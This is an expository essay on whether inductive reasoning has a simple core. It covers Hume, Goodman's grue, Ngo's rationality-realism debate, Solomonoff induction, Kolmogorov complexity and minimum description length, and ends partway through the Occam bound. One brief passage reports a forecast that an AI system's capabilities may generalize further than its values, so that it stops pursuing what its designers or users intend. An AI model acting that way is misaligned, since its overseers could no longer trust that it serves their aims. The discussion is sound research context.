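# Does good inductive reasoning have a simple core that generalizes?

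## What it would mean for induction to have a simple core

Inductive reasoning means inferring something unobserved from what has been observed, when the evidence does not logically settle the answer. An astronomer reasons inductively when she fits an orbit to a few nights of sightings and predicts where the comet will appear next month. So does a doctor who expects a drug to help the next patient because it helped the last thousand. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as essentially automated induction. Inductive conclusions are always provisional, because a new observation can overturn them.

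People manage induction in subjects that have little in common, from tracking animals to particle physics, and a single AI model can now answer questions in law, chemistry and programming. Some researchers explain this breadth by proposing that good induction has a simple core, one compact principle that a learner can pick up on some tasks and then apply to the rest. Others think there is no such principle, only many skills that each fit their own subject. Before anyone built a learning machine, philosophers had worked out much of what the principle would have to accomplish.

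### Hume's problem

Bread nourished people yesterday, and everyone expects it to nourish them tomorrow. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked for the missing step in the reasoning from that observation to the expectation. He accepted that people make this inference, and he thought only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience.

Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument around the Uniformity Principle, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The inference about bread presupposes this principle, so the principle needs support. Hume recognised two kinds of argument that might provide it. A demonstrative argument, like a proof in geometry, can establish only what it would be contradictory to deny, and there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change and the next loaf will poison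 whoever eats it. The other kind is an argument from experience, that nature will remain uniform because it has been uniform so far. But that argument is itself an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and Hume described anyone who offers it as "going in a circle".

Past success therefore supports induction only for someone who already trusts it. Hume gave a psychological explanation for why people rely on induction anyway. Once they have experienced flame and heat together often enough, custom leads them to expect heat when they see flame, without any argument.

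Philosophers have challenged almost every step of this reasoning. Kant held that we can know some substantive truths about the world a priori, without appeal to observation. Popper thought science could manage with conjecture and attempted refutation. Others give up on certainty and look for an a priori argument that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. This approach bears most directly on the idea of a simple core, because an argument for a probable conclusion has to start by assigning probabilities to the ways the world might go, and that assignment needs its own defence.

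A simple core would not have to solve Hume's problem of induction. A compact rule could work extremely well even if nobody could show, without circular reasoning, that it will work tomorrow. Hume's argument does, however, rule out the easiest defence of any proposed rule, which is that it has always worked so far.

### Grue, and why every learner needs a bias

Even if one trusts induction, the rule "expect the future to resemble the past" does not by itself tell anyone what to expect, as the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents his riddle through a gemologist who has examined many emeralds before some future time *t* and found them all green. Goodman called a thing *grue* if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if no one examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald the gemologist has examined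 is therefore grue as well as green, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But if all emeralds are green, the first one examined after *t* will be green, whereas if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

Goodman answered the natural objection that "grue" is a rigged word because its definition mentions a time and the definition of "green" does not. He defined *bleen* to apply to things examined before *t* if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so the English word would look rigged to them. The two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or logic shows which one is right for prediction.

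Goodman favored "green" over "grue" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more predictions. This seems to describe human practice correctly, but it gives no reason to think that familiar words fit the world, and it doesn't help a learner with no history of past predictions. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, proposes a new answer and argues that ruling out "grue" alone would not be enough, because the riddle concerns which scientific models can legitimately support predictions.

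The same difficulty arises in arithmetic, without colour words. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example using the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock does at 12. An unknown function f sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, sends 0 to 0. The function f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the data equally well, because the added product is zero at all three observed points, but it sends 0 to 9.

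Someone might object that the second function comes from the large family of cubic polynomials, flexible enough to fit almost any three points, while the first comes from the small family of straight lines. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that the second function belongs to a small family too. The cubics that begin x³ − 4x² and end in a constant 9 + 0, with only the x-coefficient free,

 number just 19, and freeing the constant as well brings the count to 361, exactly as many as there are straight lines. Such a family looks tailored to the data, but only to someone who already prefers straight lines.

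Whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data equally well is its *inductive bias*. A learner with none would have no grounds for any prediction at all. One exact way to state a bias is a *prior*, the set of weights that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees data. Bayes' rule then fixes how the data change the weights:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if all emeralds are green ÷ probability of the data if all are grue)

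Suppose a learner starts out favouring green over grue by 1,000 to 1. Both hypotheses predict every observation before *t* with certainty, so the fraction in brackets equals 1, and the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after ten thousand emeralds. The observations have ruled out many other hypotheses, such as "all emeralds are red", but the learner's preference for green over grue came entirely from the prior.

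*Generalization* is success on cases outside the training data. It is *in distribution* when the new cases are of the same kind as the training cases, and *out of distribution* when they are of a different kind. The emerald example shows why the difference matters. If one learner is biased towards green and another towards grue, and both are trained on nine tenths of the emeralds from before *t*, both will get perfect scores on the remaining tenth. No test on emeralds from before *t*, however large, can distinguish the two learners, because their predictions differ only after *t*.

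### Three readings of "simple core"

Every learner has some bias, so the claim that induction has a simple core must be that the right bias, or the right way of acquiring one, is compact. People who make this claim can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that there is a *simple standard*, a short definition of ideal induction, whether or not anything can compute it. The best-known candidate is Ray Solomonoff's prior, which weights every possible program by its length. No computer can calculate it, and Ebtekar and colleagues present it as an ideal of learning with unlimited computing power.

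Engineers are more likely to mean a *simple learner*, a short training procedure that becomes good at almost any task, given data and computing power. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that building human ideas about thinking into AI systems does not help in the long run. One of his examples, which Ebtekar and colleagues cite, is image recognition, where neural networks with only a little built-in structure greatly outperformed systems that relied on hand-designed visual features. Methods with even weaker built-in structure have since largely replaced those networks.

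The remaining reading is that a trained system succeeds across tasks because it has learned a *simple mechanism*, meaning one compact, general way of reasoning.

Each of these can hold without the others. Perfect play in chess can be defined briefly as following every line of play to its end and choosing the move that guarantees the best result against any reply. No machine can carry that out, and the definition doesn't explain how to train a strong player or how a strong player thinks. A simple standard for induction might be just as impractical, and explain just as little about how real learners are trained or how they reason.

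Natural selection is, loosely speaking, a simple learner. Organisms copy themselves with variation, the ones that fail to reproduce drop out, and the cycle repeats. Ebtekar and colleagues build a toy model in which selection changes a population exactly as Bayes' rule changes a prior. The same short procedure has worked in oceans, deserts and hot springs, and it has produced a huge collection of special tricks, such as gills, echolocation and antifreeze in the blood of polar fish. No compact mechanism unites them, and no biologist can define a perfectly fit organism. Gradient descent, the usual rule for training neural networks, is about as short. It measures the network's error, slightly changes each adjustable number in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The result could be one general reasoner or thousands of separate tricks for rhyme, arithmetic and French verbs, and we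 can't tell which from the brevity of the rule.

A simple mechanism can result from a messy learning process. Long multiplication is compact and works on numbers of any size, though teaching it may take years of drill and correction. A simple mechanism also doesn't need an ideal standard behind it. The rule "expect the new case to turn out like the most similar old one" is compact and works well in many trades, even though it relies on an ordinary sense of "similar" that nobody has defined for all cases.

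Some researchers who expect very capable AI do not expect it to have a tidy mechanism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has predicted that the first minds humanity makes will be piles of "messily interconnected kludges" (quoted in a comment on Altair's *Agent foundations*, 2025). There may also be no sharp line between tricks and reasoning. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected when MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described the language model GPT-3 as a shallow pattern-memoriser. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and reasoning. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start representing them abstractly and inferring some parts from others, and that if the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model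 of that world.

### Momentum or fitness

Ngo had already given the wider dispute its best-known formulation. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, dates his phrase "realism about rationality" to September 2018. He asked whether rationality is more like momentum or more like biological fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Biologists can't do without the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought this would remain true, because a full account would have to describe more or less the whole organism and its environment. A realist about rationality, in his sense, expects reasoning to resemble momentum. Ngo was sceptical, partly because intelligence looked messy to him in humans, animals and neural networks.

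Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that extends Solomonoff's prior from prediction to action. The definition is short, but AIXI works by brute force over all possible programs. Ngo refused to count theories of this kind in the realist's favour, for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple yet powerful description of biology. That is fair if the aim is to understand actual minds. But there could still be a simple standard, though it might explain very little about those minds.

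The most obvious evidence against Ngo's view is that human intelligence copes with many domains it never evolved to handle. He replied that an animal can thrive in a new environment without fitness becoming any easier to formalise. This is a good reason not to infer a compact core directly from wide generalization. It is less convincing as an explanation of how far human reasoning extends, since a rat that colonises an island still needs food and shelter much as it did before, whereas number theory has little in common with foraging.

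Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, rejected the framing. He thought rationality was probably closer to fitness, but that this hardly mattered, because biologists study fitness productively without an exact formula for it. He thought researchers should want the equivalent of evolutionary theory for agents. Ngo responded by narrowing his claim to the limiting case. A creature can be more or less fit, but "perfect fitness" may mean nothing, and he suspected the same of perfect rationality. This is a doubt about the simple standard described above, and it doesn't bear on the simple learner.

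The question became pressing because some researchers, including Yudkowsky and Soares (2022), expect an AI system's capabilities to generalize further than its values. Such a system would stay competent in situations very different from its training, but it would no longer aim at what its designers or users intend.

Ngo has since moved towards the view he criticized. In a comment under Altair's essay, around September or October 2025, he wrote that his position had changed dramatically and he now basically endorsed something very close to rationality realism, though he would have to reread his old post to say how close. In the original debate he had offered sociology as a field where people who start from elegant equations go wrong, but he now wanted researchers to treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

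Ngo did not commit to a single compact principle. In the same comment, he endorsed another participant's picture of a broad field that includes Turing on computation, Darwin on evolution and Pascal on probability. That participant had offered the picture as a reason not to expect one final theory of agents. Because Ngo included ethics, he also could not easily claim that reasoning has laws to discover while values do not.

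## The universal prior, which weights every program by its length

One part of rationality, predicting what comes next, has had a definition since the 1960s, though Ngo suspected that "perfect rationality" might mean nothing. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) gave each sequence of symbols a probability that depends on the length of the input a general-purpose computer needs to print it. He presented few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, made the framework precise at the start of the 1970s, and Marcus Hutter later became one of its main advocates. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the framework solves the problem of induction.

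### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol of a sequence, and other kinds of problems can be put in this form. A doctor, for example, can write her records as a sequence, with each patient's symptoms followed by the diagnosis, and put a new patient's symptoms at the end. The next symbol is then the diagnosis she wants. Rathmanner and Hutter recast classification and curve fitting in the same way. The symbols can come from any alphabet, but the examples below use only 0s and 1s.

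The hypotheses are computer programs, which are themselves strings of 0s and 1s. They run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure any other computer can. There are many such machines, and the one a theorist chooses is called the *reference machine*.

Solomonoff's method treats every program on that machine as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), so every extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are the *universal prior*. As data arrive, the predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with them. The surviving programs keep their original weights, and the predicted probability that the next symbol is 0 is the share of their total weight that belongs to programs that output 0 next.

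Rathmanner and Hutter trace the method to two old pieces of advice that seem to conflict. Epicurus recommended keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham is famous for recommending the simplest. The weighted vote follows both by giving every program a starting weight above zero and giving long programs low ones.

One way to justify halving a program's weight for each extra bit is to imagine filling the machine's input tape by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the tape begins with a particular 10-bit program is 2^(−10), and for an 11-bit program it is half that. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines the universal prior as the probability that the machine's output starts with a given string when its input is coin flips. The same weights also come from treating all long tapes as equally likely. Among the tapes of 30 bits, 2^20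 begin with a given 10-bit program and only 2^10 begin with a given 20-bit program, so the shorter program gets 1,024 times the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a basic justification of Occam's razor.

The weights also have to behave like probabilities, so their total cannot exceed 1. The usual way to ensure this is to require that no complete program is the beginning of another. A run of coin tosses can then start with at most one program, so the chances of all the programs add up to at most 1.

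### Kolmogorov complexity

A sequence usually has many programs that print it, and the shortest of them measures how complex the sequence is. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x on a reference machine U is

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, illustrate the idea with two strings of a million digits. The phrase "one million ones" fully describes the first, and a program hardly longer than that phrase can print it. The second records a million coin tosses, and describing it would probably take about a million bits. The phrase "a million coin tosses" doesn't tell a program which string to print, because it fits an enormous number of them.

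Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shortest program for a string x tends to account for most of the string's total weight. The probability of x under the universal prior is therefore roughly 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of that shortest program in bits.

All of these lengths depend on the reference machine, just as the length of a recipe depends on the language it is in. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this matters. Take two universal machines, A and B. Because B is universal, somebody can write an interpreter for it, a program that makes B run A's programs. Let the interpreter be c bits long. Anyone who has a program that prints x on A can put the interpreter in front of it and print x on B, and so

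K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c

An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality with its own constant, and neither constant depends on x. If both interpreters are 2,000 bits long, the complexities of any string on the two machines differ by at most 2,000 bits, which is tiny for a string whose complexity is ten million bits.

For a string of twenty digits, however, 2,000 bits outweighs everything else, and a contrived machine can make any chosen string look simple. Critics emphasize this problem. Supporters reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. The machine is the only free parameter in the definition, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

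### A pattern and a program that breaks it

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. Suppose also that on some reference machine a 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 20-bit program prints those ten digits and then only 1s. (Real lengths would depend on the machine.) The first program predicts that the next digit is 0, and the second predicts 1.

The starting weights are 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024, and 2^(−20), or about 1 in a million. Both programs have printed the data exactly, so both survive, and the odds between them are what they were at the outset:

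2^(−10) ÷ 2^(−20) = 2^10 = 1,024 to 1

If these were the only two programs, the predicted probability of a 0 would be 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If a 1 appeared instead, the shorter program would be ruled out and the longer one would make every later prediction.

The full mixture contains many other programs, and they can shift the odds a good deal. If fifty 20-bit programs broke the pattern at this point, the odds for 0 against them would fall to about 20 to 1. So the prediction depends on the number of rivals as well as the length of the shortest one.

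Emeralds work the same way. A program for "green" can print the same symbol forever, while a program for "grue" also has to contain the date on which the colour changes. The extra bits for the date lower its weight. (On a machine built around grue and bleen it would be the other way round, which is Goodman's symmetry again in the choice of reference machine.)

After a run of n ones, the universal prior gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, because a program that ends the run exactly there has to specify n. Round numbers take less code to specify than random-looking ones, so a zero is slightly more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this may seem absurd, but they argue that simple numbers do mark real events more often. The effect is also small. The probabilities of a zero over all n have a finite sum, so the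 peaks at round numbers must become rare or low.

### Why no rival can gain much

The main argument for the universal prior is a guarantee that has a very short proof and applies to any mixture of predictors. The guarantee requires a way to score the predictors.

Under *log loss*, a predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that occurred has a loss of −log p, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is zero if the predictor gave the symbol probability 1, one bit if it gave 1/2, and two bits if it gave 1/4. A predictor's *regret* is its total loss minus a rival's on the same data.

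Some hypotheses involve chance, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, so the proof lets each predictor assign probabilities instead of printing a single answer. Write μ_i(x) for the probability that predictor i gives to the whole sequence x. This is the product of the probabilities it gave to each symbol in turn, so its total log loss is −log μ_i(x). Now form a mixture ξ (the Greek letter xi) in which predictor i has the positive starting weight w(i):

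ξ(x) = w(1)μ_1(x) + w(2)μ_2(x) + w(3)μ_3(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μ_i(x)

Taking −log of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ_i(x) − log w(i)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is predictor i's total loss, so the mixture's regret against predictor i is at most −log w(i). Mathematicians call the middle inequality *dominance*, because the probability the mixture assigns is never below a fixed fraction of the probability any of its members assigns.

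Under the universal prior, a rival with a 100-bit program has weight 2^(−100), and −log w(i) is 100. That rival can beat the mixture by at most about 100 bits in total, however long the sequence runs. Over a million predictions, this averages at most a ten-thousandth of a bit each. If the rival predicts perfectly, its loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the true symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

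The proof doesn't depend on where x came from. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, the bound would hold even if an adversary chose every symbol. But the bound only compares the mixture with other predictors. On a sequence of real coin tosses, every predictor does badly, including the mixture.

The proof also doesn't depend on simplicity. Any positive weights give the same form of guarantee, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical survey of the field, concludes that the guarantee comes from dominance and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. He is right about the form of the guarantee, but the program lengths determine its size. The weights cannot total more than 1, so a mixture that gives some rivals more weight has to give others less. With weights of 2^(−length), the mixture's total log loss in bits exceeds each rival's by at most the number of bits it takes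 to write that rival down. Rathmanner and Hutter add that any other reasonable prior gives about the same bounds or weaker ones.

Extending the guarantee to everything computable requires choosing which programs go into the mixture. Levin's essential contribution was to include programs that get stuck as well as those that always deliver a probability. No mechanical procedure can list only the programs that always deliver one, because no procedure can tell in general whether a program will get stuck. For a program that gets stuck, the probabilities of 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that no further symbol ever comes. A machine can list Levin's larger collection, and the mixture of all its members is itself a member. This mixture also agrees, up to a constant factor, with the coin-flip definition.

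### Convergence when the source is computable

The regret bound compares predictors with each other. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a result that compares the mixture's predictions with the true probabilities. This result assumes that the data come from a computable process, which may be random as long as a program can calculate its probabilities.

The simplest case is a process that always produces the same sequence, such as alternating 0s and 1s. A program that prints the sequence has zero loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most K bits, where K is the complexity of the sequence. In natural logarithms, this bound is K × ln 2, or about 0.69 × K. If the mixture gives the true next symbol probability p, its loss in natural logarithms is at least 1 − p, the probability it gave to the wrong symbol. The probabilities it gives to wrong symbols over an infinite sequence therefore add up to at most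 about 0.69 × K, which is less than 7 for the alternating pattern with its 10-bit program. An infinite series of positive numbers can have a finite sum only if the numbers shrink towards zero, so the mixture becomes almost certain of each coming digit.

When a source is random, the best prediction is the source's own probability, such as 70% for a computable coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Let μ be the source and K(μ) the length of the shortest program for it. Solomonoff proved that if we square the difference between the mixture's probability and the true one for each of the two possible symbols at every step, the expected sum of these squares over all steps is less than K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant. The mixture's predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

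*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls dominance the central ingredient in the proof. When the data come from μ, the mixture's expected extra loss at each step, measured in natural logarithms, is at least as large as that step's squared differences. The regret bound caps the total extra loss, so it also caps the total of the squared differences.

The cap is low enough to be useful. If the source has a 100-bit program and we ignore the constant, the squares total less than 70. Each step at which the mixture's probability is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.02 to that total, so the expected number of such steps in an infinite sequence is below about 3,500.

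In the terms of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the mixture "merges strongly" with every computable source, which means that its probabilities approach the true ones for events arbitrarily far in the future as well as for the next symbol.

### What "universal" covers

The prior is called universal because it covers everything computable. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could work out by a fixed procedure. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this includes essentially every environment science has dealt with, because scientific models consist of precise rules. Quantum mechanics is included too if the machine has a supply of random bits.

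The regret bound does not depend on nature being computable, an assumption that Sterkenburg thinks is difficult to evaluate. A supporter of the universal prior can restrict only the rivals to computable methods, on the ground that people can't use any others. Sterkenburg compares this with an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed and tried to show that it succeeds if any method does.

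If a coin's bias is an incomputable number, no program describes the coin exactly, but a short program can still estimate the bias from the tosses so far and steadily improve its estimates. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that program's by at most a fixed number of bits, so the mixture predicts the coin nearly as well. Rathmanner and Hutter prove more generally that the mixture does well in an incomputable environment whenever some computable predictor does.

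They also credit the universal prior with settling some old difficulties about evidence, most clearly the problem of confirming general laws. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible proportion of black ravens as equally likely. After a thousand black ravens, it gives a probability of 99.9% that the next one will be black. But if there are a million ravens in the world, it gives a probability of only about 0.1% that all of them are black, and for an infinite population that probability is zero however many ravens anyone has seen. This is because Laplace's starting assumption gives no weight to the exact proportion 100%. The universal prior gives positive weight to every computable law, including "always black", and under it the probability of that law approaches 1 as the black ravens accumulate.

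Bayes' rule also doesn't specify how to treat a hypothesis that somebody invents only after seeing the data. The universal prior does, because it gives every computable hypothesis a weight based on its length before any data arrive. A theory tailored to the observations gets less weight because it has to encode them, which makes it longer. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of Earth-centred astronomy, which added epicycles, extra circles on the planets' orbits, to fit each new observation.

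Based on results like these, they conclude that Solomonoff solved inductive reasoning in much the same sense that classical logic solved deductive reasoning. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, are more guarded. Sterkenburg quotes them as writing that the approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem.

How much of Hume's problem this solves depends on what happens to the assumption that the future resembles the past. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on future errors that makes this visible. After n observations x, the expected total of the errors still to come (on a measure closely related to the squared differences above) is at most

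(K(μ | x) + K(n)) × ln 2 + a constant

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for the source when the program can consult the observations. If the future is like the past, the observations contain most of what such a program needs, and this number is small. If bread is going to turn poisonous next week, the program has to include the change, and the number is larger. Hume's uniformity has become a quantity in the bound instead of a premise of the argument. That is a real gain in clarity, and the proof is not circular. But nobody can read off from past loaves how large the quantity is, so a person who asks why the next loaf will nourish still gets an answer with an "if" in it.

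### Running time and early predictions

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs. A 100-bit program that needs a billion years to produce each digit has the same weight as one that produces each digit immediately. Ebtekar and colleagues deliberately ignore running time too. Levin devised a computable measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Solomonoff maintained in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* in 2009 that the prior's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". But Rathmanner and Hutter described the approximations that existed in 2011 as either infeasible or fairly crude.

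Even with unlimited computing power, the guarantee can be uninformative for a long time. If the shortest program for some source is a million bits long, the mixture's regret against it is at most a million bits. A predictor that always answers "50%" loses exactly one bit per digit, so it also loses a million bits over the first million digits. Up to that point, the bound does not guarantee that the mixture has done any better than guessing.

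It may well have done better, because much of a complicated source can be easy to learn. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of an image that takes about a million bits to describe and repeats forever. The original bound allows errors on the order of a million. After the image has appeared once, a short program can copy it from the record, and the bound on future errors drops to a small constant.

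They recommend a similar remedy for short sequences in general, which is to put everything already known, up to the whole of science if possible, before the new data. The relevant program is then the shortest one that can draw on all that knowledge. This can greatly reduce the number of errors, but Lattimore and Hutter observe that Solomonoff's theory limits only the total number of errors on a deterministic sequence, not when they may occur. A predictor with three errors left might make them on the next three digits, or make the first of them after a thousand years of perfect predictions.

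## Minimum description length and what compression guarantees

Nobody can compute the universal prior, and on short sequences its predictions depend heavily on the reference machine. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed *minimum description length* (MDL), a more modest method that statisticians can run. The statistician chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest total encoding of hypothesis plus data. Grünwald writes in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that Kolmogorov's work inspired Rissanen, who did not yet know of Solomonoff's.

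MDL becomes computable by replacing the general-purpose programming language with a narrower code, chosen so that the statistician can always find the shortest description. A code built around polynomials will compress a table of points that lie near a curve, but it won't compress the digits of π, even though a short program can print them. Grünwald accepts this loss because no computable method could find every regularity.

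### Two-part codes

In the original version of MDL, the total length has two parts:

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to write down the data D with the help of H. For a table of heights and falling times, H might be a formula, and the bits in L(D | H) would record the small differences between its predictions and the measurements. A wiggly curve through every point makes L(D | H) tiny, but the curve itself takes many bits to write down.

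A hypothesis H that gives the data probability p encodes them in −log₂ p bits, which equals its log loss. The length L(H) of the code for H itself has the same role as program length in the universal prior. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−L(H)) add up to at most 1 (the *Kraft inequality*), so choosing a code for hypotheses amounts to choosing a prior. The hypothesis with the shortest total length, L(H) − log₂ p, is then the one with the largest product of weight and probability. Two-part MDL uses only that hypothesis, whereas the universal prior averages over all programs consistent with the data.

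Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 flips. A code for a fair coin uses one bit per flip, or 1,000 bits. A code for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time uses −log₂ 0.7, or 0.515 bits, for each head and −log₂ 0.3, or 1.737 bits, for each tail. The heads take 360 bits and the tails 521, for a total of about 881.

The biased code also has to include the number 70%. With a thousand flips, we can't distinguish biases much closer than 1/√1000, or about three percentage points. That leaves about 32 distinguishable values, and specifying one of them takes 5 bits. The total is about 886 bits, which is 114 fewer than the fair-coin code.

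With 7 heads in 10 flips, the proportion is the same, but MDL selects the fair coin. The biased code takes 8.8 bits for the data and 1.7 for the parameter, about 10.5 in total, against 10 for the fair coin. MDL keeps the fair coin until there is enough data for the biased code to save more bits than the parameter adds. In general, *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) explains that a well-behaved family of hypotheses with k adjustable numbers adds about (k/2) log₂ n bits for n observations, plus a constant that the coin calculation leaves out.

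### One code for a whole family

That constant depends on how the hypotheses are written down, and for small samples it can decide the outcome. Rissanen's later, refined version avoids the problem by encoding the data in one part, with a single code for the whole family. For the coin, this code starts with the probability of each possible sequence of n flips under the bias that fits that sequence best. Because the bias is fitted separately to each sequence, these probabilities add up to more than 1. Dividing each by their sum gives proper probabilities, which define a code.

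The logarithm of the sum measures the family's flexibility, or how well it can fit arbitrary data. It is also the code's regret against the best member of the family in hindsight. This regret is the same for every sequence, and no other code has a smaller worst-case regret. For 10 flips the sum is 4.66, which adds 2.2 bits, and for 1,000 flips it is about 40, which adds 5.3. The totals are 11.0 and 887 bits, so neither conclusion changes. For 14 heads in 20 flips, the two versions disagree. The rough two-part calculation gives 19.8 bits and selects the biased coin, while the refined code gives 20.3 and selects the fair one.

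The number of parameters doesn't fully measure a model's flexibility. Grünwald describes two formulas from psychology that relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Stevens' formula is a power law and Fechner's is logarithmic, and each has two free parameters. When researchers generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula, Stevens' formula fitted the sample better than Fechner's 67% of the time. Refined MDL gives Stevens' formula a larger penalty for its flexibility, so it selects Fechner's when both fit equally well.

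The statistician still has to decide which families to compare. If there are infinitely many, she also has to assign each one a code length, which brings back some of the earlier arbitrariness.

### Simple models of a complicated world

A person can prefer short descriptions without believing that the truth is simple, as Rissanen did. The computer scientist Geoffrey Webb assumed otherwise when he asked what use simple models are in a complex world. Rissanen did not even want to assume that the data came from some true probability distribution. He treated hypotheses as languages for describing regularities in the data. Grünwald concludes that MDL is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false.

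His example is a curve that no polynomial matches exactly, such as the exponential function, observed with noise. Given a few points, MDL picks a low-degree polynomial. As the number of points grows, it picks higher degrees, and with high probability the chosen polynomials converge to the true curve. A learner who started with a high degree would have fitted the noise and made very poor predictions.

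Grünwald and Roos make a similar point about choosing which of many variables to use in a forecast. A statistician may give short codes to forecasts that use few variables without believing that only a few variables matter. She hopes that a few will predict reasonably well and may expect to need more later. A Bayesian who gives a hypothesis a high prior, by contrast, is saying that it is likely to be true, or at least that acting as if it were true will give the best predictions.

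This is a good answer to Webb, but it still relies on assumptions about the world. To state precisely why overfitting is worse than underfitting, Grünwald has to suppose that one of the candidate distributions generates the data. The strategy also depends on future data coming from the same source as past data, which is the assumption Hume identified.

### How short is short enough

Even in a restricted code, finding the shortest description can take far too long, and practical learners settle for something close. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, worked out how close it has to be. Their learner predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. Before each prediction it picks a hypothesis whose score is nearly the lowest available, where the score is

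λ × L(H) + L(data so far | H)

and λ sets how heavily the length of the hypothesis counts. The true source is assumed to be among the hypotheses.

If λ is at least 1 and a learner's score is always within a fixed number of bits of the minimum, its expected total squared prediction error is finite, however long the sequence runs. If λ is below 1, the score penalizes long hypotheses too little. A learner can then meet the condition by copying the data into its hypothesis, and its total error can be infinite.

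A tolerance expressed as a percentage is unsafe at any λ. Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and a learner that may exceed the minimum by 1%. Over a million flips the best code needs about 881,000 bits, so the learner may use about 8,800 extra. A code for a 65% coin uses only about 8,100 extra. Both amounts grow in proportion to the number of flips, so the learner can go on predicting 65% forever. A fixed allowance of 100 bits would normally rule out the 65% coin after about 12,000 flips, but ordinary neural network training doesn't guarantee a fixed allowance.

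Following one hypothesis at a time can lead to much larger errors even when the minimization is exact. Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error grows in proportion to the length of the source's program. The bound that Li and colleagues prove grows in proportion to 2 raised to that length, and they show that this is essentially unavoidable in the worst case. For a source with a 20-bit program, Solomonoff's bound is about 14 plus a constant, while theirs is a multiple of about a million, because the learner may have to discard a million wrong hypotheses one by one.

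### The Occam bound

Short descriptions also come with a different kind of guarantee, which holds even if the true source is not among the hypotheses. Suppose a learner sees n labelled examples drawn independently from one fixed source, such as photographs marked "seabass" or "not seabass", and picks a rule h for labelling new ones. The rule's *training error* is the share of these examples it mislabels, and its *true error* is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. The *Occam bound* limits how far the true error can exceed the training error.

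The proof starts with a single rule that somebody chose before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, implies that the probability of its true error exceeding its training error by more than ε is at most

e^(−2nε²)

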